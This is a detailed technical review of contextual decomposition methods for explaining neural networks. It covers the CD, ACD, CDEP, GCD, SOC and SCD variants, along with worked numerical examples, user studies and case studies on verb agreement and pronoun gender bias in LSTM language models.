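where βₜ adds up Wᵢ · xₜ₊ᵢ over the characters in S and γₜ adds up the same products over the others, for i from 0 to n − 1. The intercept b stays separate until the ReLU. There, Godin and colleagues treat β, γ and b as three inputs and average each one's contribution over all six orders of adding them, as the LSTM version does for tanh. They then count the intercept's contribution as irrelevant.

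Suppose the chosen characters contribute 4 to a filter, the others −2, and the intercept 1, so that the ReLU outputs 3. Averaging gives 3.33 to the chosen characters, −1.17 to the others and 0.83 to the intercept. The relevant part is 3.33, and the irrelevant part, which includes the intercept's share, is −0.33.

Max-pooling needs its own rule, because taking the highest β and the highest γ separately would break the exact sum. If a filter has β = 4 and γ = −1 at one position, and β = 1 and γ = 4 at another, the totals are 3 and 5, and the network keeps the 5. The separate maxima, 4 and 4, add up to 8. Godin and colleagues find the position with the highest total and pass on both of its parts, here 1 and 4. The chosen characters get no credit for the β of 4 at the other position, which is reasonable, since the network discarded that position's value too.

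### The planted character

To check these rules, Godin and colleagues added an artificial character to the front of some Spanish words labelled singular or plural. A singular word received it with probability p and a plural word with probability 1 − p, so the character fully determines the label at p = 1 and carries no information at p = 0.5. They trained networks at values of p from 1 down to 0.5, with five random seeds each, and counted how often the artificial character scored highest among the characters in a singular word.

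At p = 1 the network classified every singular word correctly, and the planted character ranked first every time. As p fell, the word's real ending ranked first more often, and at p = 0.5 the planted character was irrelevant. The test would have exposed a gross error in the rules. But it is an easy test, since deleting characters one at a time would presumably also find a character that determines the answer by itself. It also checks only which character ranks first, so it provides little evidence on whether 3.33 is a better share than some other number.

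A second test compared the scores with word segmentations made by hand. In the Spanish "económicas", for example, the "a" marks the feminine and the "s" the plural. Godin and colleagues tested 755 pairs of a word and a grammatical feature in Finnish, Spanish and Swedish. For each pair, they checked whether the characters marked by hand scored higher than any other set of the same size in the word. They did in at least half of the pairs in almost every setting. When the test considered only sets of consecutive characters and counted a match if the marked characters were among the top two, the share rose to between 76% and 93%, depending on the language and the type of network.

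The mismatches are hard to interpret. In the Swedish "kronor", the plural suffix is "or". The convolutional network's top pair was "o" and "r", but for an LSTM that reads the word in both directions it was "k" and "r", with "o" and "r" second. Godin and colleagues think the LSTM relied more on the combination of root and suffix. The difference could equally come from how CD divides credit in the two architectures, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

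Godin and colleagues also asked how the convolutional network handles exceptions. Many feminine Spanish words end in "a", but so does the verb form "gusta" ("likes"). CD gave the final "a" a positive score for feminine and the stem "gust" a negative one, and the network correctly classified the word as not feminine. They then compared 199 non-feminine words ending in "a" that the network got right with 44 that it wrongly called feminine. The strongest positive scores did not differ between the groups (p = 1.000). The strongest negative scores differed somewhat, but not significantly at their threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.070). They nevertheless concluded that the network decides by finding enough negative evidence to outweigh the "a". This explanation is plausible and fits "gusta", but the statistics are only suggestive.

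### Two changes for deep image networks

Singh and colleagues began with rules much like those Godin and colleagues developed independently. These rules did not perform well on deep networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so Singh's team made two changes and kept the rule for max-pooling.

The first change concerns the intercept. Instead of treating it as irrelevant, they share it between the two parts in proportion to their absolute sizes:

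βᵢ = Wβᵢ₋₁ + b · |Wβᵢ₋₁| / (|Wβᵢ₋₁| + |Wγᵢ₋₁|)

γᵢ = Wγᵢ₋₁ + b · |Wγᵢ₋₁| / (|Wβᵢ₋₁| + |Wγᵢ₋₁|)

The second change replaces the averaging rule for the ReLU:

βᵢ = ReLU(βᵢ₋₁)

γᵢ = ReLU(βᵢ₋₁ + γᵢ₋₁) − ReLU(βᵢ₋₁)

In the example above, with inputs of 4 and −2 and an intercept of 1, the chosen features now receive two thirds of the intercept. The two parts become 4.67 and −1.67, and the ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output is still 3, but the relevant part has grown from 3.33 to 4.67.

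The ReLU rule is easier to judge without an intercept. With β = 3 and γ = −2, β adds 3 to the output if it is added before γ, but only 1 if it is added after. The averaging rule gives β the mean, 2, while the new rule considers only the first order and gives it 3. The next table compares the rules on this example and two others.

| β | γ | Output | Averaging rule (β, γ) | New rule (β, γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
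| 3 | −2 | 1 | 2, −1 | 3, −2 |
| −2 | 3 | 1 | −1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | −5 | 0 | 1.5, −1.5 | 3, −3 |

In the second row, the chosen features lower the unit's output from 3 to 1. The averaging rule gives them −1, but the new rule gives them 0, because under it the relevant part can never be negative just after a ReLU. (A patch can still have a negative score, since later layers may give a positive part a negative weight.) In the third row, the unit is switched off and outputs 0, yet the new rule passes on a relevant part of 3.

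The rest of the image now has very little influence on a patch's β. Linear layers and the new ReLU rule compute β from the previous layer's β, so the surroundings can affect the patch's score only through the share of each intercept assigned to β and the position that max-pooling selects. The score is therefore similar to the one obtained by blanking out everything except the patch and running the network, a baseline that Singh and colleagues call build-up. They compared the two on the image network VGG-16 and found that the activations were similar in early layers and diverged in later ones.

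The advantage of the proportional intercept rule is that the score of the whole image equals the logit, because γ is then zero everywhere and β receives every intercept in full. A tree of groups needs this property if the score at its top is to match the prediction. Under the rules of Godin and colleagues, the score of a whole word leaves out whatever they credited to the intercepts.

Singh and colleagues support the two changes with heat maps in their supplement, which compare the first version, each change separately, and both together. Sharing the intercept made the maps less noisy. The new ReLU rule stopped scores from becoming unrealistically large in areas that "should not be influencing the model's decision". In a photograph of a crane, for instance, the scores at the crane's location improved. On the smaller networks for film reviews and handwritten digits, the two changes made little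 difference. Judging the maps this way depends on what a person expects the network to look at. Networks sometimes rely on backgrounds, and a map that correctly showed this would look wrong to that person. A deletion test, such as the one Arras and colleagues ran on sentences, would have measured how well each version matched the network.

Singh and colleagues present the result as a method for arbitrary architectures, but it works only if someone supplies a rule for every type of layer. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), which proposes a rival method, makes this objection and adds that networks based on attention might be difficult or impossible to decompose. According to its PyPI page, *Hierarchical neural-net interpretations (ACD)*, the official code should work for any layer found in the image networks AlexNet, VGG or ResNet, but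 other networks may need a custom function. The doubt about attention was too strong, since Jin and colleagues soon tested a version of CD on the transformer BERT.

### Growing a tree of phrases

A 20-word sentence contains 210 unbroken phrases, and an image contains vastly more possible patches. CD can score any of them but doesn't indicate which ones are worth looking at. Singh and colleagues therefore added a search procedure, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which works as follows:

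1. Score every single feature (a word, or a small patch of an image) and place it in a queue, highest score first.
2. Take the highest-ranked groups out of the queue and add them to the tree.
3. Extend each of these groups by one neighbouring word or patch, in every possible way.
4. Score each extended group, subtract the score of the group it grew from, and place it in the queue ranked by this difference.
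5. Repeat from step 2. For text, the procedure ends when it has selected every word. For images, it ends after a fixed number of rounds and then merges the remaining groups one by one.

The number of groups selected in step 2 depends on a setting k, which was 90 for text and 95 for images. The paper defines k as a margin around the highest score in its prose but as a percentile in its pseudocode, and the two definitions can select different groups.

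Singh and colleagues illustrate the procedure with "not very good". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scores for the positive class are these:

| Group | Score |
|---|---|
| good | 2.0 |
| very | 0.3 |
| not | −0.5 |
| very good | 3.5 |
| not very good | −3.0 |

"Good" leaves the queue first. Its only neighbour is "very", so the procedure scores "very good" and ranks it at 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5. That puts it ahead of the two remaining words, so it joins the tree next. The full phrase "not very good" ranks at −3.0 − 3.5 = −6.5, the lowest in the queue, so it joins last. The tree shows that "very" strengthens "good" and that "not" reverses the result. Because the ranking uses signed numbers, the tree depends on the class it explains. For the negative class, the signs flip and the tree starts from "not".

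Singh and colleagues call the difference in step 4 an interaction, but their pseudocode subtracts only the score of the group that is growing. To detect negation, Murdoch and colleagues subtracted the scores of both parts from the score of the whole, which for "very good" gives 3.5 − 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.2. The two calculations differ most when the new word has a strong score of its own. If "great" and "fun" each score 2 and "great fun" scores 4, the words do not interact, yet the pseudocode gives the pair a score of 2, higher than "very good". *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) defines the interaction score as the difference between the combined group and "the original groups", in the plural, which is closer to the earlier definition. To read an ACD tree as a map of interactions, it is better to compute the full subtraction at each merge.

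In one example, an LSTM wrongly classified a negative film review as positive. The tree showed the right sign for both a positive phrase about "a great ensemble cast" and a longer negative phrase saying that the cast couldn't lift the film out of the ordinary. The error appeared only where the two phrases joined, which suggests the network had learned to combine them wrongly. A list of word scores could not have shown where the error arose.

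The other main example is a photograph that VGG-16 labelled "puck". ACD picked out two separate regions, the puck and the hockey player's skates, and the score for "puck" rose clearly above those of the other leading classes only when the regions merged. Singh and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to treat skates as evidence for pucks because of a bias in the training photographs, which could cause errors elsewhere. Editing the skates out of the picture would test this directly.

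### Do the trees help people?

Singh and colleagues tested ACD on eleven graduate students at their own university, who had all taken a machine learning class. The students first saw explanations of two networks' predictions and had to pick the more accurate network. The researchers made the weaker network by shuffling some of the stronger one's weights. This reduced accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8% on film reviews (SST), from 97.7% to 79.6% on handwritten digits (MNIST), and from 42.8% to 32.3% on ImageNet.

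Each question showed explanations of two predictions, one that only the first network got right and one that only the second got right, so students could not simply choose the network with the correct answer. Each student answered three questions for every combination of dataset and method. The four methods were ACD, CD without a tree, integrated gradients and occlusion.

On the film reviews, students did better than chance only with ACD and CD. ACD's lead over integrated gradients and occlusion was statistically significant, but its lead over CD was not. On the digits, ACD did about as well as the others. On ImageNet, only ACD beat chance, and its leads over the other methods had p-values between 0.07 and 0.15.

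The study was too small to settle much. It collected 33 answers per method and dataset, three from each of eleven students, so two methods had to differ by roughly 20 percentage points to reach the usual 5% threshold in a one-sided test. The answers were also not fully independent, because all the students saw the same three sets of examples. For text, the results support CD scores over the two older methods but give no good reason to think the tree adds anything. For images, a benefit from the tree is plausible but unproven.

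In the second task, students saw four explanations of the same correct prediction and ranked them by how much each made them trust the network. Singh and colleagues scored the rankings from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). ACD averaged 3.5 on ImageNet and beat every other method on both ImageNet and the film reviews (p < 0.005). On the digits, only its lead over occlusion was significant.

These are the clearest results in the study, but they do not measure accuracy. The students ranked explanations only for correct predictions. An explanation method that made wrong predictions look equally trustworthy would have scored just as well, and it would mislead anyone using it to audit a network. The task of choosing between networks is closer to what an auditor needs, but the evidence for ACD was weaker there.

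### Stability under adversarial changes

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give the wrong answer. Singh and colleagues tested whether such changes would also rearrange the tree. They applied five standard attacks to images of handwritten digits, built trees for the original and altered images, and ranked the pixels by the order in which they joined each tree. They averaged the correlation between the two rankings over the original and new predicted classes and over 100 randomly chosen predictions. For comparison, they built trees the same way from occlusion scores instead of CD scores.

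| Attack | ACD | Trees built with occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.762 | 0.259 |
| DeepFool | 0.694 | 0.202 |
| Boundary | 0.684 | 0.155 |
| Gradient | 0.662 | 0.196 |
| FGSM | 0.590 | 0.131 |

ACD's trees were far more stable under every attack. Singh and colleagues infer that the trees capture fundamental features of an image and are largely immune to the noise that adversarial examples exploit. But this stability could also be a flaw in an explanation method. The attack changed the network's answer, so something in its computation must have changed, and a faithful explanation should show where. A method that gave every image of a zero the same tree would score a perfect 1.0. High correlations are a good sign if the tree's scores changed while its shape stayed the same, but the correlation measures only the order in which pixels joined, so it can't show whether the scores changed.

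The comparison also cannot show that the new rules for intercepts and ReLUs help, because it used a small digit classifier, and those rules made little difference on networks of that kind. It does show that CD scores are more stable than occlusion scores when both are used in the same procedure.

### Penalising unwanted scores during training

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, used the scores to correct a network. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

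total loss = prediction error + λ · Σ |β(S) − target(S)|

The user sets a target score for each feature group S, such as zero for a patch of colour that happens to accompany one class. The weight of the penalty is λ. Because CD computes β during the forward pass, ordinary training can minimise the penalty directly, whereas penalising gradients requires computing the gradient of a gradient.

In one experiment, Rieger and colleagues gave every digit its own colour in the training images and inverted the colours in the test images. An ordinary network learned the colours and got 0.2% of the test images right. They then penalised the CD scores of single pixels, which can show colour but not shape, without penalising the scores of groups of pixels. Accuracy rose to 31.0%. The better of two gradient-based methods reached 10.0%, no better than guessing. This use depends on CD's ability to score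 a group separately from its members.

An independent comparison by Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, was less favourable. It tested six such methods on digits with a grey square that revealed the answer during training. CDEP raised test accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when the user marked the square as irrelevant, but also by 17.8 points when the marked regions were arbitrary. If the marking hardly matters, most of the gain must come from some general effect of the penalty on training, and Friedrich and colleagues therefore question the method's reliability. On photographs of skin lesions, where Rieger and colleagues had reported small gains, none of the six methods improved test accuracy. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) reports better results from training the network to give the same answer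 when the irrelevant regions change, which doesn't require an explanation method to measure how much those regions contributed.

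## Which interactions should count as relevant?

Under the original rule, a phrase loses credit whenever words outside it help open a gate for its content. Jumelet and colleagues object that this discards information a language model clearly uses. In "The boys near the car greet", the choice of "greet" over "greets" depends only on "boys". But the network has to store the plural until a verb is due, and only the words in between indicate when that is. The gates that store and release the plural therefore respond partly to "near the car", so the original rule moves that share of the subject's influence to the irrelevant part.

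Generalised contextual decomposition (GCD) lets the analyst choose which products count as relevant. The analyst can trace a phrase, as before, or the network's own intercepts, or a phrase without the intercepts' contribution.

### Fifteen products and three settings

Because GCD merges the current word's input with β or γ, each gate is a sum of three contributions, from the phrase, the other words and the intercept. Multiplying the forget gate by the old cell state, which has two parts, gives six products. Multiplying the input gate by the new content, which also has three contributions, gives nine more. This table sorts the fifteen products by where the gate's share and the content come from.

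| Gate share × content | Products | Original rule | IN | INTERCEPT* | ¬INTERCEPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase × phrase | 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Phrase × intercept, or the reverse | 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Other words × phrase | 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Phrase × other words | 2 | no | no | no | no |
| Intercept × intercept | 1 | no | only at words in the phrase | yes | no |
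| Other words × intercept, or the reverse | 3 | no | no | no | no |
| Other words × other words | 2 | no | no | no | no |

The main setting, IN, includes the original five products as relevant, plus the two in which other words open a gate for the phrase's content. While the network is reading the phrase, IN also includes the product of two intercepts, as the 2018 program already did.

INTERCEPT* treats every word as outside the phrase, so "phrase" in the table means whatever has built up from the intercepts and the network's starting state. Jumelet and colleagues take that starting state from the activations after a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker, because starting from zeros worked less well. The words in the sentence still affect the result by opening and closing gates for this material. ¬INTERCEPT traces a phrase but drops every product that involves an intercept.

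GCD treats gates and content differently, following *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017), whose version of layer-wise relevance propagation gives no credit to the gates. GCD is less strict, because a phrase still gets credit for opening a gate to an intercept's content.

GCD also splits the output gate, which Murdoch and colleagues did not split. The published equations partly conflict with the argument. The formula for the hidden state credits the phrase only with the gate shares from the phrase and the intercept, and the new products appear only in the formula for the cell state. If the code follows the equations, the subject still loses credit to the words before the verb at the output gate, which releases the number information.

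### What the extra products change

In the earlier example, a gate of 0.9 (0.6 from the phrase, 0.3 from other words) scaled a content value of 0.3 (0.5 from the phrase, −0.2 from other words), for a total of 0.27. The original rule gives the phrase 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. IN adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the relevant part becomes 0.45 and the irrelevant part −0.18. Counting the other mixed product (0.6 × −0.2) instead gives the phrase 0.18, and counting both gives it 0.33. The total is 0.27 in all four cases.

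The 0.45 is the phrase's content multiplied by the whole gate. The same simplification applies to memory. Under IN, the relevant part of the old cell state shrinks at each word by exactly the factor that the forget gate applies to the cell:

relevant part carried over = fₜ ⊙ βᶜₜ₋₁

This removes two oddities of the original rule. In the earlier examples, the relevant part of the phrase that the cell stores for five words is 0.77 instead of 0.17, and the relevant part of the phrase followed by "but" is 0.1 instead of 0.7. IN is the more sensible way to measure how much of a phrase's content reaches the output in a given sentence.

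IN is a worse choice for finding interactions by subtraction, as in the negation test. If the two sources in the example are A and B, the original rule gives A 0.30, B −0.06 and the pair 0.27. Subtracting the individual scores from the pair's score leaves an interaction of 0.03, the sum of the two mixed products. IN gives A 0.45, B −0.18 and the pair 0.27, which leaves nothing. Under IN, A's score already includes B's effect on the gate, so the subtraction misses most of any interaction that works through a gate. Saphra and Lopez, who wanted to measure interactions, kept the original assignment.

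Jumelet and colleagues report no results for the original set of products, so their only argument for adding the two new ones is their reasoning about verbs.

### Number agreement

They applied GCD to an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units, which Kristina Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. In a network with several layers, the relevant and irrelevant parts pass up through the layers as well as forward from word to word. The test sentences came from *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), for which Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues generated 600 per condition from short lists of nouns, verbs and prepositions.

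Most of the analysis concerns sentences of the form "The boy near the cars greets". The second noun is called an attractor because it can pull the verb towards the wrong number. The subject and attractor can each be singular (S) or plural (P), which gives the conditions SS, SP, PS and PP, where the first letter gives the subject's number.

In one experiment, Jumelet and colleagues computed the share of each verb form's logit that came from each word. A plural subject made the largest contribution to a plural verb. A singular subject contributed surprisingly little to a singular verb, and much of that verb's score came from words that have no number.

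For each sentence, they then discarded all of the network's information except the part counted as relevant under one of the settings, and checked whether the correct verb form still scored higher than the wrong one. If the network relied only on the subject, accuracy should rise once the attractor can no longer interfere. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the correct form scored higher.

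| Condition | Full network | Subject only (IN) | Intercepts only (INTERCEPT*) | Subject without intercepts (¬INTERCEPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, no attractor | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| Plural, no attractor | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| SS | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| SP | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| PS | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| PP | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

In the table's conditions with a plural subject, the subject's own contribution was always enough to get the verb right. The gain over the full network was largest in a condition outside the table, where a proper name separates a plural subject from its verb ("the boys near Pat greet"). The full network got 68.9% of these right, and the subject alone got 98.3%. With a singular subject, the subject alone did worse than the full network unless the attractor was plural, so the network must have gotten some of its evidence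 for the singular from elsewhere.

The intercepts are one such source. On their own, they gave the correct form in 98.8% of SP sentences and 0.0% of PS sentences. Both figures arise because the intercepts pick the singular almost regardless of the sentence, which is right when the subject is singular and wrong when it is plural.

Jumelet and colleagues call this default reasoning. They argue that the network predicts a singular verb unless it receives enough evidence for a plural one, and that this default is stored in its weights. Verb frequency does not explain the default. The plural forms of the test verbs occurred more than five times as often in the training corpus as the singular forms, presumably mostly because a form like "greet" is also the infinitive and the form used with "I", "you" and "we".

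The final layer, the decoder, does reflect that frequency. It adds its own intercept to each word's logit, and these intercepts are higher on average for plural verbs. The network therefore leans towards the singular in its gates and towards the plural in its decoder. The decoder's leaning explains the low 73.3% for singular subjects in the simplest sentences. Without the decoder's intercepts, the figure is 91.3%.

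### Pronouns

The second case study examines which noun the network relied on when it predicted the pronoun in sentences such as "The monk liked the nun, because she was always nice to him." Accuracy can't measure this, because "he" would have been just as correct as "she", but a decomposition can estimate it.

Jumelet and colleagues built their sentences from templates in WinoBias, a test set for gender bias by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues. One version used nouns with unambiguous gender, such as "king" and "bride". The other used job titles that are neutral in meaning but stereotyped, such as "doctor" and "nurse". Each version had 500 sentences per combination of male (M) and female (F) subject and object. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which "he" scored higher than "she", for the full network and for the subject's contribution without the decoder's intercepts.

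| Subject and object | Unambiguous: full network | Unambiguous: subject only | Stereotyped: full network | Stereotyped: subject only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM | 100 | 93.2 | 100 | 100 |
| MF | 58.6 | 86.4 | 94.6 | 99.6 |
| FM | 37.0 | 0.6 | 88.8 | 77.4 |
| FF | 1.2 | 0.8 | 84.6 | 75.6 |

When the nouns had an unambiguous gender, the contributions made sense. A male subject raised "he" above "she" in most sentences, and a female subject almost never did. When the two nouns differed in gender, the full network leaned slightly towards the subject's gender, even though the object was closer to the pronoun.

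The masculine default appeared in two places. The intercepts inside the LSTM, traced alone, favored "he" over "she" in 92% to 98% of the unambiguous sentences. The decoder's intercepts then added 7.75 to the logit of "he" and 6.09 to that of "she". This gap of 1.66 multiplies the odds of "he" over "she" by about 5.3 regardless of the words in the sentence, which is enough to outweigh a single noun. In the FF sentences, the female subject's contribution favored "he" in 0.8% of cases without the decoder's intercepts and in 77.2% with them. The masculine default matches the corpus, where "he" was nearly four times as common as "she". But the singular default went against corpus frequency, so Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the default class does not follow directly from how often each form occurs. They say that settling the question would take a wider range of models.

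Even when a sentence contained two stereotypically female job titles, the full network gave "he" the higher score 84.6% of the time. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the network treats stereotypically male jobs as male but does not treat stereotypically female jobs as female.

On its own, a stereotypically female subject such as "nurse" still favoured "he" in about three quarters of cases. Some of this preference may come from the network's default and not from anything it associates with nurses, because the score for a phrase under IN includes products of the phrase with the intercepts, and the intercepts favour "he". The setting without intercepts would separate these two sources, but the pronoun results do not include it. The results do show that "nurse" is much weaker evidence for "she" than "bride" is.

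### Where the intercept goes in the ordering

All these figures depend on how much of each gate the method assigns to its intercept. Jumelet and colleagues originally put the intercept first in every ordering, as Murdoch and colleagues had, and did not notice how much this mattered until after peer review. They then recomputed everything with all orderings, moved the old figures to an appendix, and wrote that the change "did, fortunately, not qualitatively change our conclusions".

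The results for intercepts alone support that statement. With the intercept first, the intercepts alone gave the correct verb in 100% of SP sentences and 0% of PS sentences, compared with 98.8% and 0.0% after the change. On pronouns, they favoured "he" in every sentence under both schemes once the decoder's intercepts were included. Scores for the subject under IN also changed little in sentences with attractors, but fell from 100% to 73.3% in the simplest singular sentences.

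The setting without intercepts came out very differently.

| Condition | Intercept first | All orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Singular, no attractor | 7.7 | 69.7 |
| Plural, no attractor | 65.7 | 100 |
| SS | 14.8 | 72.7 |
| SP | 14.3 | 60.5 |
| PS | 82.7 | 100 |
| PP | 81.0 | 99.8 |

Jumelet and colleagues point out in their appendix that both columns show the same pattern, with singular sentences depending on the intercepts more than plural ones do. That is correct, but the size of the dependence differs between the two schemes. In the simplest singular sentences, removing the intercepts cut the subject's accuracy from 100% to 7.7% under the old scheme, but only from 73.3% to 69.7% under the new one. The drop under the new scheme was larger in the sentences with attractors, at 20 points for SS and 30 for SP.

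The columns also differ on how much a noun contributes by itself. With the intercept first, the plural verb won almost as often in attractor sentences with a plural subject (about 82%) as in those with a singular subject (about 85%), so the subject's own number made little difference. With all orderings, the plural verb won in 27% to 40% of the sentences with a singular subject and in practically all of those with a plural one. Without the intercepts, a noun therefore appears to carry almost no information about number in the first case, but a fair amount in the second.

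The main text describes the network without intercepts as having "a strong preference towards plural verbs", which fits the old figures better than the new ones. In the new figures, singular subjects still produced the singular verb more often than not, and did so in 84% to 91% of sentences when the decoder's intercepts were also left out. The claim that the intercepts favour the singular therefore still holds with the new method, but the stronger claim, that the choice of a singular verb cannot evidently be traced to information in the input, looks doubtful.

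Neither team chose its ordering by testing it against the network's behaviour on agreement, so we cannot tell from their reasons whether 69.7% or 7.7% is more accurate.

### Is the singular really the default?

Intervening on the network itself gives a more direct check, and Lakretz and colleagues had already done this on the same LSTM. They set each unit's activation to zero in turn and found two units that mattered far more than the rest for agreement over a distance. Accuracy on PS sentences fell from 92.0% to 48.0% without the plural unit, and accuracy on SP sentences fell from 87.2% to 54.2% without the singular unit. The network therefore stores the singular explicitly in its own unit, at least when there is a plural attractor. When subject and attractor agreed, removing the plural unit reduced accuracy from 99.0% to 78.3%, while removing the singular unit lowered it by less than ten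 points. One would expect this difference if the network defaults to the singular when evidence is missing.

An observer could not guess from the full network's errors the near-total preference for the singular that GCD attributes to the intercepts. When a common noun came between the subject and the verb, the network handled plural subjects better than singular ones (92.0% against 87.2%). Lakretz and colleagues suggest that it may fall back on the raw frequency of the verb forms, which favours the plural. When a proper name came between them, it handled plural subjects much worse than singular ones.

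Studies of transformers have found biases towards both singular and plural verbs. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) measured how many times more probable the correct verb form was than the wrong one in GPT-2. The ratio was always higher for plural subjects. They suggest that plural verbs may be the default, and cite the GCD paper as finding this in LSTMs, although it reported the opposite. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 GPT-2 models from scratch and found a bias towards plural verbs early in training, which persisted in the harder sentence types.

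Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, examined three transformers with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as short lists of features. They found many features that mark plural nouns and almost none that mark singular ones. In the smallest model, Pythia-70m, plural nouns worked mainly by suppressing a feature that otherwise selects singular verbs. This result is close to what Jumelet and colleagues described, although the method is unrelated and requires no choice of orderings or interaction terms. It does involve other choices, since training sparse autoencoders discourages negative values and may favour a code that marks only one side of a contrast.

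These results are compatible because "default" can mean two things. A network can learn a high output baseline for plural verbs from their frequency and still represent the plural internally as the marked case that needs evidence. The LSTM's decoder and gate intercepts show this combination.

A follow-up that shares two of the GCD paper's three authors is harder to reconcile with it. In *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) trained new LSTMs on English and Dutch Wikipedia text, again with two layers of 650 units. They also trained models that add a single attention head to an LSTM. For each sentence, they checked whether GCD gave the subject a higher score for the correct verb form than for the wrong one.

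| English model, simplest sentences | Verb correct | Subject's score favours the correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, singular subject | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| LSTM, plural subject | 96.3% | 35.7% |
| With attention, singular subject | 94.0% | 93.3% |
| With attention, plural subject | 99.3% | 11.7% |

In Gulordava's LSTM, the contribution of a plural subject favoured the plural verb in 100% of these sentences. In the new English LSTM it did so in only 35.7%, though the network was right 96.3% of the time. The Dutch LSTM showed little difference between singular and plural subjects (65.4% and 58.6%). Kersten and colleagues considered whether a singular bias could explain the results, but found no sign of one in their models' accuracy and left the cause open. GCD gave nearly opposite results for plural subjects in two English LSTMs of the same size, so the default it found in one of them may not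 be a general property of LSTMs.

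## Does the relevant part depend on the words outside the phrase?

Jumelet and colleagues changed the rules so that a phrase keeps its credit when other words open a gate for its content, which makes the phrase's score depend on those words. Murdoch and colleagues had defined β as the contribution made "solely" by the phrase, and Jin and colleagues argue that such a score should instead stay the same when the surrounding words change. They showed that both CD and ACD break this requirement, proposed a repair, and ran the first test of the method on a transformer.

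### How the rest of the sentence enters the score

Jin and colleagues call their requirement context independence. If φ(p, x) is the score of phrase p in sentence x, and x̃ is another sentence that contains p, then φ(p, x) should equal φ(p, x̃).

CD breaks the requirement at every nonlinear function. Without an intercept, its rule for a function σ is

β′ = ½[σ(β + γ) − σ(γ)] + ½[σ(β) − σ(0)]

The first bracket contains γ, which comes from the rest of the sentence. In ACD, γ enters through the phrase's share of each intercept, |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|). Suppose a phrase adds 1 to the input of a layer in two different sentences:

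| Rule | Other words add −0.5 | Other words add 3 |
|---|---|---|
| CD, tanh | 0.843 | 0.383 |
| ACD, linear layer with an intercept of 1 | 1.667 | 1.250 |

The phrase loses more than half of its credit in the second sentence under CD, and a quarter under ACD.

This dependence causes the most error when an analyst subtracts scores to find interactions. Suppose words A and B add 1 and 0.5 to a tanh that has no other input. CD gives A 0.602, B 0.303 and the pair 0.905, so subtracting the words' scores from the pair's score gives zero. But the words do interact, because A alone would produce 0.762 and B alone 0.462, a total of 1.224, while together they produce only 0.905. The difference of 0.319 is the interaction, and CD has already subtracted half of it from each word's score. Jin and colleagues therefore define the effect of combining two phrases as the score of the combination minus the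 scores of each phrase on its own. CD can still detect interactions between a gate and its content, which may be why the negation test on LSTMs worked.

### Averaging over other sentences

To measure a phrase on its own, Jin and colleagues remove it from many sentences and average the change in the model's score. Most long phrases appear too rarely in a dataset for this, so they train a language model on the same data and use it to generate new words around the phrase. They replace only words next to the phrase. In their main experiments, they replaced up to 10 words and drew 20 samples for each phrase.

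The simpler of their two algorithms is sampling and occlusion (SOC). For each sampled context, SOC runs the model once with the phrase and once with padding in its place, then averages the differences. Jin and colleagues illustrate the sampling with the word "very" in "The film is very interesting". With invented scores and two samples, the calculation might look like this:

| Sampled sentence | Score with "very" | Score without "very" | Difference |
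|---|---|---|---|
| The film is very interesting | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| The film is very dull | −3.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

The average is 0, which makes sense because "very" has no sentiment of its own. Its strengthening effect on "interesting" would appear as an interaction between the two words. SOC doesn't need access to the network's internals, but scoring one phrase with 20 samples takes 40 runs of the model.

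Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) applies the same idea at each nonlinear function inside the network. It runs the sampled sentences through the model, records the input h that each function receives, and computes

β′ = average of [σ(h) − σ(h − β)]

Suppose the phrase again adds 1 to the input of a tanh, and the other words add −0.5, 0.5 and 3 in three sampled sentences. Removing the phrase changes the output by 0.924, 0.443 and 0.004, and β′ is the average of these changes, 0.457. SCD gives the phrase this value in all three sentences, while CD gives it 0.843, 0.602 and 0.383. The irrelevant part is again the rest of the true activation.

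SCD also drops the half of CD's formula that adds the phrase first, and it treats products differently. For a gate β₁ + γ₁ and content β₂ + γ₂, the relevant part is the average of (β₁ + γ₁)(β₂ + γ₂) − γ₁γ₂. Every product that involves the phrase counts as relevant, including the interaction terms β₁γ₂ and γ₁β₂.

The independence is only approximate, because words more than N places from the phrase stay fixed and affect which new words the language model produces. Jin and colleagues found that their results improved as N grew and then levelled off, which fits their view that words seldom interact with distant ones.

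Giving the model only the phrase also produces a score that ignores the context, and it takes less computation. Jin and colleagues call this baseline Direct Feed. To show how it can fail, they trained an LSTM on the usual reviews plus isolated words with reversed labels. The model classified whole reviews as accurately as before, but Direct Feed's word scores had a correlation of −0.38 with the coefficients of a simple linear model. The correlations for SCD and SOC stayed above 0.60. A model's response to a fragment unlike its training data can be a poor guide to how it uses that fragment in a sentence.

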